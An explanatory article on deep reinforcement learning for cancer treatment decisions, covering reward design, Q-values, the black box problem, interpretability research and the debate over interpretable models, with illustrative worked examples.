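# Deep Reinforcement Learning in Cancer Treatment: The Black Box Problem and Disagreement Between Clinician and Algorithm

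## What does a deep reinforcement learning system do in cancer treatment?

Deep reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose a sequence of actions, using numerical scores for their results. Researchers have tried it on cancer treatment, where an action may be a radiation dose, a month on or off a drug, or the date of the next scan. The trained network recommends an action without giving a reason that an oncologist can check, which is the simplest form of the black box problem. This matters most when the oncologist would have chosen a different action, because they have no reasoning from the network to compare with their own.

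### A treatment course as a series of decisions

An oncologist rarely decides a patient's whole treatment at once. In immunotherapy, for example, the review *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* lists several decisions: whether to start with one drug or a combination, whether to step up treatment after an early scan, whether to interrupt it after an immune side effect, and whether to stop after a lasting response. Statisticians call a set of rules for making such a series of decisions a dynamic treatment regime. It has one rule per stage, and each rule takes the patient's history up to that point and returns a treatment. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) use this definition in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a systematic review of 46 studies, and consider reinforcement learning well suited to finding such rules.

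An oncologist might decide at each monthly visit whether to give or pause a drug that shrinks a patient's tumour but also makes the patient ill. For a system that learns to make this decision, the *state* is the description of the patient it receives at each visit, such as tumour size, a blood marker and the dose so far. The *action* is the choice to give or pause the drug. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens next, and so defines the system's goal. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action.

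People have to choose the size of each reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Dynamic Treatment Regimes from Medical Registry Data through Deep Q-network*, used the records of 6,021 patients who had received donor stem cells, mostly for leukaemia. Their system chose drugs against graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The system received a reward of 1 if the patient was alive at the next stage without relapse or graft-versus-host disease. The reward was 0.8 for the acute form of the disease, 0.7 for the chronic form and 0 for death. Liu and colleagues describe this scale as a heuristic measure of quality of life. Two stages lived with the chronic form add up to 1.4, which is more than the total of 1 for one healthy stage followed by death.

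A month's reward is a poor guide to a month's treatment, since the benefit may arrive much later. Reinforcement learning deals with this through the *Q-value*, the estimated total of future reward if the system takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, define it for a long course as the expected value of

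R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

starting from the present state and action. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Gazi and colleagues read it as the chance that the course goes on to another decision, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) decisions. With γ = 0.9 and monthly visits, that is ten months. A relapse five years away would enter today's Q-value at less than 0.2 per cent of its weight, so a developer who cares about five-year survival needs a γ much closer to 1.

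### The treat-or-pause calculation

The system does not have to wait for the end of the course to estimate a Q-value. It can use the reward for this month plus its own estimate of the value of the next visit:

Q(s,a) = r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the state at the next visit. The "max" term is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available at that visit.

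The following numbers are only an illustration. Giving the drug costs 0.1 in side effects this month, and the best option at the next visit then has a Q-value of 0.8. Pausing costs nothing now, but the tumour grows a little and the best option next month is worth 0.7. With γ = 0.9:

- Give the drug: −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62
- Pause the drug: 0 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The system recommends a pause because pausing scores 0.63 and giving the drug scores 0.62, and it offers the oncologist no other reason. The scores don't show whether the tumour is responding, whether the patient's blood counts are too low, or whether a similar patient once did badly. The difference is also small. If the developers had scored a month of side effects at −0.08, giving the drug would have come to 0.64 and the system would have recommended the drug instead.

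The values 0.8 and 0.7 are themselves estimates, and they are nearly arbitrary at the start of training. For each month of treatment in its data, the training program calculates the right-hand side of the formula and compares it with the network's current estimate. If the network estimates the value of giving the drug at 0.50 and the formula gives 0.62, the program adjusts the network slightly to narrow the gap. Over many repetitions, the effect of a late event spreads back through earlier visits, so that a relapse in month twelve lowers the estimated value of a choice in month three. If the same choice leads to different results in different patients, the estimate moves towards the average of those results.

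All this assumes that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next, an assumption called the Markov property. Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, point out that most situations in clinical oncology break this assumption, because some of the relevant information is hidden from the system and often from the clinician too. Other systems also use states, actions and rewards, but learn the policy directly, or learn a policy and a value together. These suit doses on a continuous scale, where a program cannot list every action and compare Q-values.

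### What the neural network replaces

The simplest version of the method stores Q-values in a table with one row per state and one column per action. If tumour size, blood marker and past dose each fall into one of ten bands, the table has 1,000 rows, and a person with enough time could read it. Ten variables with ten bands each would need ten billion rows. Nearly all would stay empty, because no hospital has seen that many patients.

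A neural network takes the variables as inputs and computes a Q-value for each action, so no table is needed. Because patients with similar records tend to receive similar values, the network can produce a value for a combination of variables that was not in its training data. This is useful but also hazardous, because the value for an unfamiliar patient looks the same as the value for a familiar one.

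There are strong reasons to use deep reinforcement learning in oncology. Treatment decisions involve many variables and many possible actions. Liu and colleagues counted 283 combinations of 18 drugs that doctors had prescribed for acute graft-versus-host disease. An earlier study of the same problem, using simpler methods, had reduced it to two stages with two options each. The effects of treatment can also appear late, as when a tumour shrinks quickly and then becomes resistant. Oncologists also have to balance survival, side effects, cost and the burden of hospital visits, which can conflict. The reward combines these goals into one number.

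Using a deep network makes a reinforcement learning system harder to understand. A *black box* is a system whose users can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. An *interpretable model*, such as a short table or a small decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a recommendation, produced by a separate method after the black box has been trained. It does not change the black box, and it may or may not match what the network computed.

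### Records, simulated patients and live patients

Reinforcement learning began as learning by trial and error, and in cancer care the errors would affect patients. Eckardt and colleagues say this is why developers usually use past records or simulated patients.

A system that learns from past records sees what doctors did and what followed, but cannot try treatments itself. Liu and colleagues first trained one network to predict which treatments experts would choose, then used a second to estimate Q-values for the experts' likeliest choices, which kept the system close to ordinary practice. On test patients whose actual treatment agreed with the system's advice, the average reward for acute disease was 0.717, against 0.673 for the experts' treatment overall. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.683 to 0.729 and 0.663 to 0.694), so the advantage may be due to chance. A more serious problem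 is that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures, as Zhao (2026) describes for intensive care in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. A drug that doctors reserve for the sickest patients will then look worse than it is.

A simulated patient is a set of equations for how a tumour grows and responds to treatment. The system can try thousands of courses of treatment, including reckless ones, without putting anyone at risk. But it learns only from what the equations include, so it cannot account for a side effect they leave out, however common that side effect is in real patients. Some projects combine real patient data with simulation. Tseng and colleagues had only 114 lung cancer patients to train on, so they used a generative network, which imitates the data it has seen, to produce virtual patients, and trained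 their radiation dosing system on those.

Algorithms do learn on live patients elsewhere in medicine. Gazi and colleagues describe trials in which an algorithm decides whether to send a health prompt to someone's phone and adjusts its later choices based on the response. A badly timed message is a nuisance and may lead the person to delete the app, but the same freedom to experiment is hard to defend in an oncology clinic, where a poorly chosen dose of chemotherapy can kill.

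### What researchers have used it for

Much of the work has focused on radiotherapy, where doses are measured in gray (Gy). One gray is one joule of absorbed radiation energy per kilogram of tissue. Clinics divide the total dose into sessions, called fractions, so that healthy tissue can recover in between, and *Gy per fraction* is the dose delivered in one session. Thirty fractions of 2 Gy and twenty fractions of 3 Gy both total 60 Gy, but the larger fractions generally do more damage to healthy tissue.

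*Tumour control probability* (TCP) is the estimated chance that radiation stops the tumour growing at the treated site, and *normal tissue complication probability* (NTCP) is the estimated chance that it harms healthy tissue. Both rise with the dose, so the reward has to weigh one against the other. Suppose a higher dose raises TCP from 0.70 to 0.78 and NTCP from 0.15 to 0.25. If the reward is TCP minus NTCP, it falls from 0.55 to 0.53 and the system keeps the lower dose. If complications count at half weight, the same estimates raise the reward from 0.625 to 0.655 and the system chooses the higher dose.

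**Radiation dose adaptation.** Tumours shrink and patients lose weight over weeks of radiotherapy, so the dose that was right on the first day may be wrong by the fifteenth. The action the system chooses is typically the dose for the remaining sessions. The system of Tseng and colleagues chose doses to balance tumour control against toxicity, and ARCliDS, a later system for lung and liver cancer, also advises on the daily dose. Much of the other work uses simulated tumours. Some early simulations rewarded eradication and efficient treatment but left out later complications. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* (Ghislain, Martin and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of Q-values on a two-dimensional simulated tumour, a problem small enough not to need a neural network.

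In radiotherapy planning, the oncologist has already prescribed the dose, and the system looks for machine settings that deliver it to the tumour and spare the organs nearby. The review *Deep reinforcement learning in radiation therapy planning optimization* (2024) describes the manual process as slow and heavily dependent on medical physicists. Studies of these systems often use small samples. Eckardt and colleagues cite a prostate planning system trained on 10 cases and tested on 64, and a pancreas system trained on 16 and tested on 24, whose plans were comparable in quality to clinical ones. More recently, Shaffer, Mudireddy and St‐Aubin (2026), in *A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning*, applied reinforcement learning directly to machine parameters.

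Planners have a further reason to work quickly in proton therapy, because a proton beam deposits most of its energy at one depth and a small change in the body can move that point off the tumour. *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy* reports that making a new plan by hand typically takes several days. The black box problem is in one respect milder in planning, because a physicist can inspect the finished dose map before the patient receives any radiation. That safeguard weakens when the system adjusts the beam during the session, as in *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Proton Beam Delivery Under Inter-Phase Variations*, which calls for validation on a larger group of patients.

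**Drug scheduling.** Reinforcement learning was applied to the timing of treatment pauses before it was used for this in cancer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) describes early work on planned breaks in HIV treatment, in which the system learned from data generated by a mathematical model. Cancer researchers have mostly used simulated data too. Eckardt and colleagues list simulated studies of chemotherapy dosing, of temozolomide for the brain tumour glioblastoma, and of drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. One framework adjusts the next dose according to the patient's level of neutrophils, the white blood cells that chemotherapy depletes. Hormone treatment for prostate cancer is a natural candidate for pauses, and the University of Oxford has reported on a scheduling network trained on synthetic patients. *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small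 Cell Lung Cancer* describes an algorithm that chooses treatments for lung cancer with mutations in the EGFR gene, aiming to lengthen the time before the disease progresses. The researchers put the algorithm in a free web application for oncologists to try on an experimental basis.

A deep reinforcement learning system can schedule scans as well as choose treatments. Frommeyer and colleagues describe a lung cancer system that decides when to schedule the next scan based on the size and appearance of a nodule and the patient's smoking history. Shorter intervals mean more scans and more false alarms, but longer ones risk a late diagnosis. The system had fewer missed and delayed diagnoses than guideline schedules. Their review also covers a prostate cancer model that chooses among sequences of tests and treatments.

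**Management of skin lesions.** The state can include an image of the lesion and facts about the patient, and the actions can include leaving the lesion alone, monitoring it, treating it on the surface or cutting it out. If the doctor sees the lesion only once, the formula has no term for a next visit, so the Q-value is just the expected immediate reward. Gazi and colleagues call a problem with a single decision a contextual bandit. The advice then depends on how likely each diagnosis is and on the penalties the developers chose, especially how much more they penalized a missed melanoma than an unnecessary excision.

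### How far testing on patients has gone

Recent reviews do not count the cancer systems that researchers have tested prospectively, meaning on patients followed from the start of the test. Frommeyer and colleagues do not say how many of their 46 studies included such a test. Zhao, who covers all of healthcare, gives no figure for oncology but judges that the field has many policies and little evidence from actual interventions. The review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* calls reinforcement learning less mature in clinical oncology than other kinds of machine learning. The number of prospectively tested systems is probably small, though these reviews cannot show that it is zero.

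Some published results sound more advanced than they are. Frommeyer and colleagues report that a deep Q-learning system for head and neck cancer increased survival rates by 3.73%, but they do not show that any patient was treated on its advice. Zhao warns against this specific step of turning a high estimate from old records into a claim of clinical improvement. The word "trial" needs similar care. Banumathi, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Personalized Medicine*, say that proof-of-concept trials have shown the method's value in prostate cancer hormone therapy, whereas Frommeyer and colleagues describe deep learning work on that therapy as based on a model of competition between drug-sensitive and resistant cells.

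Zhao sets out six stages of evidence: a clinically sensible formulation, data that can support the comparison, an estimate of benefit, stress tests, a prospective study and monitoring after launch. The prospective study can begin with a "silent" trial, in which the system makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. Zhao also argues that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence it should require, which puts radiation and chemotherapy among the actions that need the most.

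Reinforcement learning may reach cancer patients sooner through lower-risk decisions. *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a planned trial called ADAPTS HCT, for adolescents who have had a stem cell transplant and the parents who care for them. The patients must take medication twice a day, and the trial's tools include motivational messages and a word game that parent and child play together. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) simulates a study of this design with a state of eleven variables, including medication-taking, distress, and the burden on the patient and on the parent. The algorithm chooses among forms of encouragement and does not select drugs or doses.

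## Why can no one read the reasons off a trained network?

A developer with access to a trained network can print every number in it. Most of these numbers are weights, which set how strongly each unit responds to each of its inputs. A unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products, makes a small adjustment such as turning a negative total into zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Anyone could check one of these steps with a calculator, but the reasons for a recommendation stay hidden because no single number stands for anything an oncologist would recognise.

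*Interpretable Machine Learning Prediction of Drug-Induced QT Prolongation* (Simon, Trinkley and colleagues, 2022) describes a fairly ordinary network used to predict which hospital patients would develop a dangerous delay in the heart's electrical recovery after taking certain drugs. Answering this yes-or-no question is much simpler than planning a course of treatment, yet the network has six layers and 12,265,473 parameters (weights and similar numbers). A person reading one parameter per second without a break would need 142 days to read them all, and still could not say why the network had flagged a particular patient.

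### One unit, many concepts

The numbers are hard to read partly because training does not usually produce one unit that responds only to tumour growth and another that responds only to bone marrow damage. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why this happens in robot control, and the same reason applies to other networks. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity spreads over several units. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

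A layer with only two units, A and B, shows the problem. Suppose a growing tumour raises A by 2 and B by 1, while failing kidneys raise A by 2 and lower B by 1. A reading of 2 on unit A then fits either condition, and only unit B distinguishes them. Suppose also that a low neutrophil count raises A by 1 and B by 2. The two units now represent three conditions, and neither unit corresponds to a single condition. A real layer may have hundreds of units, and no table comes with it to show which pattern matches which condition.

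Researchers have a partial remedy called a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a larger set of features. Nearly all the features are zero at any moment, so each may follow a single concept. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied one to a robot policy, with 2,048 features and at most 64 active at once. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to a game-playing agent, and *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* discusses the method for language models in medicine. A person still has to work out what each feature stands for. The game study compared the features with concepts people had defined beforehand, which makes it hard to recognise a concept that nobody thought of.

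### The same marker, opposite doses

Even when the concepts are clearly defined, a variable may have no fixed effect on the recommendation. Suppose a rule sets next month's dose from two variables: *m*, the rise in a tumour marker since the last visit, and *t*, the number of months the patient has been on the drug.

dose in mg = 100 + 5 × m × (6 − t)

If the marker is stable, every patient gets 100 mg. If it rises by 2, a patient who has been on the drug for two months gets 140 mg, and one who has been on it for ten months gets 60 mg. This invented rule could make clinical sense because an early rise suggests that the dose is too low, while a late rise suggests resistance, in which case more drug would add side effects for little benefit.

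Whether a rising marker calls for more drug depends here on how long the patient has been treated. Averaging the marker's effect across these two patients doesn't help, because it raised one patient's dose by 40 mg and lowered the other's by 40 mg, which gives an average of zero.

The interaction is easy to see because the rule fits on one line. A network would spread it across many units, each covering part of the range, and would also contain other interactions. Thirty variables form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and the variables within any of these could interact.

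Hospital data suggest that such interactions are common enough to matter. Simon and colleagues sorted patients into four groups by their diagnoses and looked at the effect of individual drugs in each. Ondansetron, which many chemotherapy patients take for nausea, was associated with a lower risk of the heart problem in a group marked by injuries, overdoses and childbirth, but had no statistically significant association in the other groups. Separate tests can't prove that the effect differs between groups, but a network trained on the same records could still learn a different effect for each group.

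### Equally good networks with different reasons

Even if a developer could trace a recommendation to the variables behind it, a second network, trained on the same patients and just as accurate, might make the same recommendation based on different variables. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Rashomon set" as the many models whose error is close to the lowest achievable for a problem.

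Networks trained on medical data can easily come to depend on different measurements, because so many measurements move together. If tumour volume on a scan and a marker in the blood rise and fall together in most patients, one network may depend on the scan and another on the marker. Their test scores will be nearly the same, so the scores won't show that the networks give different outputs for the unusual patient whose tumour grows without releasing the marker.

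Training usually starts from random weights, so the network a hospital ends up with can depend on chance. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026), which concerns policies for pausing and resuming treatment, trained three of each type from different random starting points. Even a perfect explanation of one such policy would not show that the variables it uses are the ones that matter in the disease.

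### What reinforcement learning adds

All of this applies to any deep network, including one that only labels images. When a network labels a mole as malignant, whatever it responded to is in the picture. A treatment recommendation also depends on visits that have not happened yet. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that explanations in reinforcement learning have different requirements because past, present and future actions may all serve one long-term goal.

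The Q-value compresses those future visits into one number. In the treat-or-pause example, pausing the drug scored 0.63. That could mean a steady course worth 0.63 for every such patient, or a 70 per cent chance of a course worth 0.9 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth nothing, which also averages to 0.63. An oncologist would discuss these two cases very differently with a patient, but an ordinary Q-network outputs the same figure for both.

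The policy also changes during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* updated each policy 2,000 times, with 512 new simulated patients for every update, or just over a million patients in total. Most of them were treated by earlier versions of the policy. A weight in the final network may therefore result from a course of treatment that the final policy would never choose, so nobody can identify the cases behind a recommendation. The same study compared its policies with AT50, a clinical rule that a doctor can learn in a minute. AT50 pauses treatment when the monitored measurement falls below half its reference level and resumes it when the measurement returns to the reference level.

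Finally, a policy that departs from ordinary practice will bring patients into states that no clinician has seen. If doctors have never paused a drug for four months in a row, the records contain no patient in the fifth month. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) describes how errors build up in policies that imitate experts as they reach states missing from their training data. The network still returns a Q-value for such patients, but the oncologist has no experience of them to check it against.

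### Scale and secrecy

Rudin and colleagues call a formula a "black box" if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. It helps to distinguish the two cases because they have different remedies.

Rudin and colleagues' main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. Nobody outside the company knows the formula. It can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected people's scores. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that race was also important in COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues consider that inference mistaken. They also report that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree with a couple of variables. A court order to publish the formula might therefore solve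 much of the problem.

Publishing a deep network that recommends chemotherapy doses would help less. The hospital would receive millions of weights and face every difficulty described above. Secrecy can still make matters worse, because researchers' methods for studying a network's internals require access to them. A hospital that sends patient data to a company's server and gets a dose back cannot use those methods.

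### What researchers have found inside networks

Since about 2023 researchers have had some real success in reading the internals of trained networks. The best evidence comes from games and language.

**A plan in a puzzle-playing agent.** *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to think ahead. The agent had no built-in model of the game to plan with, and had learned from 250 million moves.

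The researchers guessed that a plan would have to specify, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. They then trained probes, very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the network's internal activity at that square. Each probe has only 160 parameters, so it can't do much calculation of its own. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Their predictions for all the squares together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

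A probe can pick up information that the network holds but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity to test whether the agent's behaviour would change. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' patterns to the activity to mark the long route as the plan. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer altered, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they added random patterns of similar size. Making the agent push a box along the long route was harder, with success in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts using the probes' patterns and 4 to 32 per cent using random ones.

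This is strong evidence, and it is about as close as anyone has come to reading a reinforcement learning agent's reasons. But a Sokoban player can see the whole board, and every push has a predictable result. The researchers could also list in advance what a plan was likely to contain. It is much less clear what to look for in an agent that treats a tumour which may or may not be developing resistance.

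**Chess concepts that people could learn.** AlphaZero is a system that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that people did not already have. They looked for patterns that go with a particular kind of plan, kept those that helped another program choose AlphaZero's moves, and discarded those they could also account for using human games. They then turned each remaining pattern into a set of chess puzzles.

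Four grandmasters solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four improved, but the percentages make the changes look larger than they are. The group went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters had to work out each concept from examples. An oncologist could perhaps learn from a treatment policy in the same way, but chess players can check a new idea by analysing the position. Schut and colleagues chose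 chess partly because the truth is easier to establish there than in medicine.

**Unspoken words in a language model.** *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for reading concepts inside Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. The researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment.

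In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the calculation, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger test, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. The replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials.

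Here a person can see an intermediate step in the reasoning, change it and watch the conclusion change. But these patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity, and the method misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express. Anthropic was studying its own models, though it also published a commentary by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who reproduced some of the findings on a different model. Cancer treatment presents a further obstacle, because the method links internal activity to possible outputs, which are words in a language model but doses in a dosing network. It would presumably reveal a tendency towards 60 mg but not the reason for it.

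**Clinical policies.** Comparable work on the internals of a treatment policy is hard to find. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* comes close, but Gross tested the policy through its inputs. The policy chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. It achieved the best survival probability possible in that benchmark. Gross removed inputs one at a time and measured how the policy's choices changed. The policy depended mainly on the doses the patient had already received and much less on how the patient's condition was developing. A doctor would want to know this before following the policy's advice, but could not learn it from the survival figure.

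Researchers can also miss such a habit because of how they set up the analysis. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, fitted simpler models to a learned policy's choices to see which variables predicted them. The analysis left out earlier feeding levels because they were trivially predictive, so it could not have detected the kind of dependence that Gross found. Some researchers examine attention weights in clinical networks, which set how much one part of the input contributes to the processing of another. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024), also on sepsis, cites evidence that these weights are only a noisy guide to what mattered.

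### Should a hospital use a black box at all?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain black boxes afterwards. A black box can be right for the wrong reason, and its users may find this out only when it fails on new patients. An explanation added later may misdescribe the model, as she and her colleagues believe happened with COMPAS. If many models are about equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), there is a better chance that one of them is simple enough to read. On this view, developers should look for such a model before asking anyone to trust a network.

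Rudin and colleagues call for interpretability except when the stakes are low or a person can check and correct the result afterwards, as with an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. Radiotherapy planning arguably falls under the second exception, as long as a physicist inspects the dose map before treatment. A recommended chemotherapy dose does not, because nobody can tell whether it is right by looking at it.

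Rudin and colleagues dispute the usual objection to readable models, which is that they are less accurate and so would lead to worse care for patients. They say there is no evidence of a general trade-off between readability and accuracy. For data in tables, where each column means something by itself, they say that most methods perform about equally well and that logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted risk factors, is often hard to beat. They cite a review of clinical prediction models by Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) in support. They accept that neural networks do better on images, but say researchers can make these networks more interpretable without losing accuracy. They also warn that published accuracy can be misleading. In one example from fertility treatment, the reported performance of a black box was too high because the test included many obvious cases.

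Simon and colleagues found a clear gap in the other direction. Using the records of 35,639 inpatients, they compared their network with a readable model based on the four patient groups and the number of high-risk drugs each patient took. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a patient who developed the heart problem above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.776 and the readable model 0.636. The choice of model also made a large difference to which patients were flagged as high risk. Each model flagged about 2,460 of the 7,128 test patients, but only 1,440 patients were on both lists.

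That result shows that a readable model can perform worse than a network. It is weaker evidence that hospitals need black boxes, because the readable model was a weak baseline. It reduced each patient to one of four groups and a count of drugs, while the network received more than 10,000 separate diagnoses and medications. A logistic regression with a few dozen well-chosen variables might have closed much of the gap, but the comparison did not include one.

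Some of the network's lead may also be misleading. Potassium and magnesium were among the medications most strongly associated with the heart problem, and Simon and colleagues suspect that doctors were giving them to treat or prevent it. A network can gain accuracy from such signs of what doctors already believed, but this makes it less useful for warning them. The researchers noticed the problem by reading a list of variables they could understand, which is the sort of benefit Rudin has in mind.

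This dispute is unsettled for treatment policies. These comparisons are about predicting an outcome, but a policy has to choose a series of actions, and nobody observes what would have happened under the alternatives. Rudin and colleagues list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten unsolved technical challenges. Their argument still makes it reasonable to ask anyone who offers a hospital a deep network for choosing cancer treatment to build the best readable policy for the same decision and show how much worse that policy performs.

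## What do the learned rewards and values tell a clinician?

An oncologist cannot interpret the weights of a trained network but can read the reward used to train it, which often fits on one line or in a small table. The reward ranks outcomes that matter to patients, so an oncologist may disagree with it. The values the network learns from the reward are harder to interpret, and some seem more informative than they are.

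### How one weight decides the dose

Suppose a system has to choose between 2 Gy and 3 Gy per fraction for the rest of a course of radiotherapy. At 2 Gy the patient's TCP is 0.60 and the NTCP is 0.10. At 3 Gy they are 0.75 and 0.25. The developers score each dose with the formula

reward = TCP − λ × NTCP

where λ (lambda) sets how heavily a complication counts against tumour control.

| λ | Reward at 2 Gy | Reward at 3 Gy | Recommended dose |
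|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 | 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625 | 3 Gy |
| 1 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 | 2 Gy |

The patient, the tumour and the predicted effects of radiation are the same in every row. A developer who sets λ at 0.5 has decided that a complication is half as bad as losing control of the tumour, and one who sets it at 2 has decided it is twice as bad. Better data would make the four probabilities more accurate but could not determine λ, which depends on how serious the complication is and on the patient. Someone who already struggles to breathe may fear lung damage more than someone who doesn't.

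Eckardt and colleagues mention multi-objective reinforcement learning as a way to put off this choice. It looks for solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Both doses in the example qualify, so the doctor and the patient would choose between them, whereas with a single reward the developers have already made that choice.

### A reward table written by dermatologists

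Doctors can set the rewards themselves, as they did in a study of skin cancer. In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) first trained an ordinary image classifier on 10,015 pictures of skin lesions. It gave a probability for each of seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and the common mole. On 1,511 new images it recognised only 61.4 per cent of the melanomas.

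Three dermatologists then agreed on a table that gave a reward or penalty for every pairing of a true diagnosis with a predicted one. Melanoma kills more people than the other skin cancers, so the researchers wanted a larger penalty for missing a melanoma. They placed a deep Q-network on top of the classifier. The network's state consisted of the classifier's seven probabilities and internal summary of the image. Its actions were the seven diagnoses, and its rewards came from the table.

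Sensitivity for melanoma rose to 79.5 per cent, so the second system identified about 136 of the 171 melanomas in the test instead of 105. The classifier had previously mistaken most of the extra ones for moles. Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma also rose, from about 79 to 87.1 per cent. The total number of wrong diagnoses increased from 298 to 333, although average accuracy, which seems to give each diagnosis equal weight, improved slightly. The second system is probably still better by the standard of the dermatologists' table, which treats some errors as much worse than others.

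Barata and colleagues next asked 89 dermatologists to diagnose images on a website and choose whether to dismiss the lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or cut it out. The dermatologists first judged each image without help, then judged it again after seeing the probabilities from one of the two systems.

| | No support | With the classifier | With the reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
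| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

The dermatologists may have done better with either system than alone partly because they took a second look, but that can't explain the difference between the systems. The mix of images may have favoured the reinforcement learner. One in five were melanomas, compared with about one in nine in the full test set, and a system that leans towards diagnosing melanoma does better when there are more of them. The dermatologists were also volunteers judging pictures, with no patient to examine or be accountable to.

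### When a simple threshold does as well

The dermatologists never tried a third option, which was the ordinary classifier with a lower threshold for suspicion. For a single decision, a reward table and a threshold can amount to the same thing. Suppose a table gives 5 points for cutting out a melanoma, −10 for dismissing one, 1 for dismissing a harmless mole and −1 for cutting one out. If *p* is the probability of melanoma, the expected rewards are:

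- Cut it out: 5*p* − (1 − *p*)
- Dismiss it: −10*p* + (1 − *p*)

Cutting it out scores higher when *p* is above 2/17 (about 12 per cent). A doctor could apply that threshold to the classifier's output without training a second network.

To compare thresholds with reinforcement learning, Barata and colleagues collected rewards and thresholds from ten experts. When the only choices were to dismiss or excise, the unadjusted classifier selected excision for 78.2 per cent of malignant lesions. Thresholds raised this to 88.9 per cent and reinforcement learning to 88.0 per cent.

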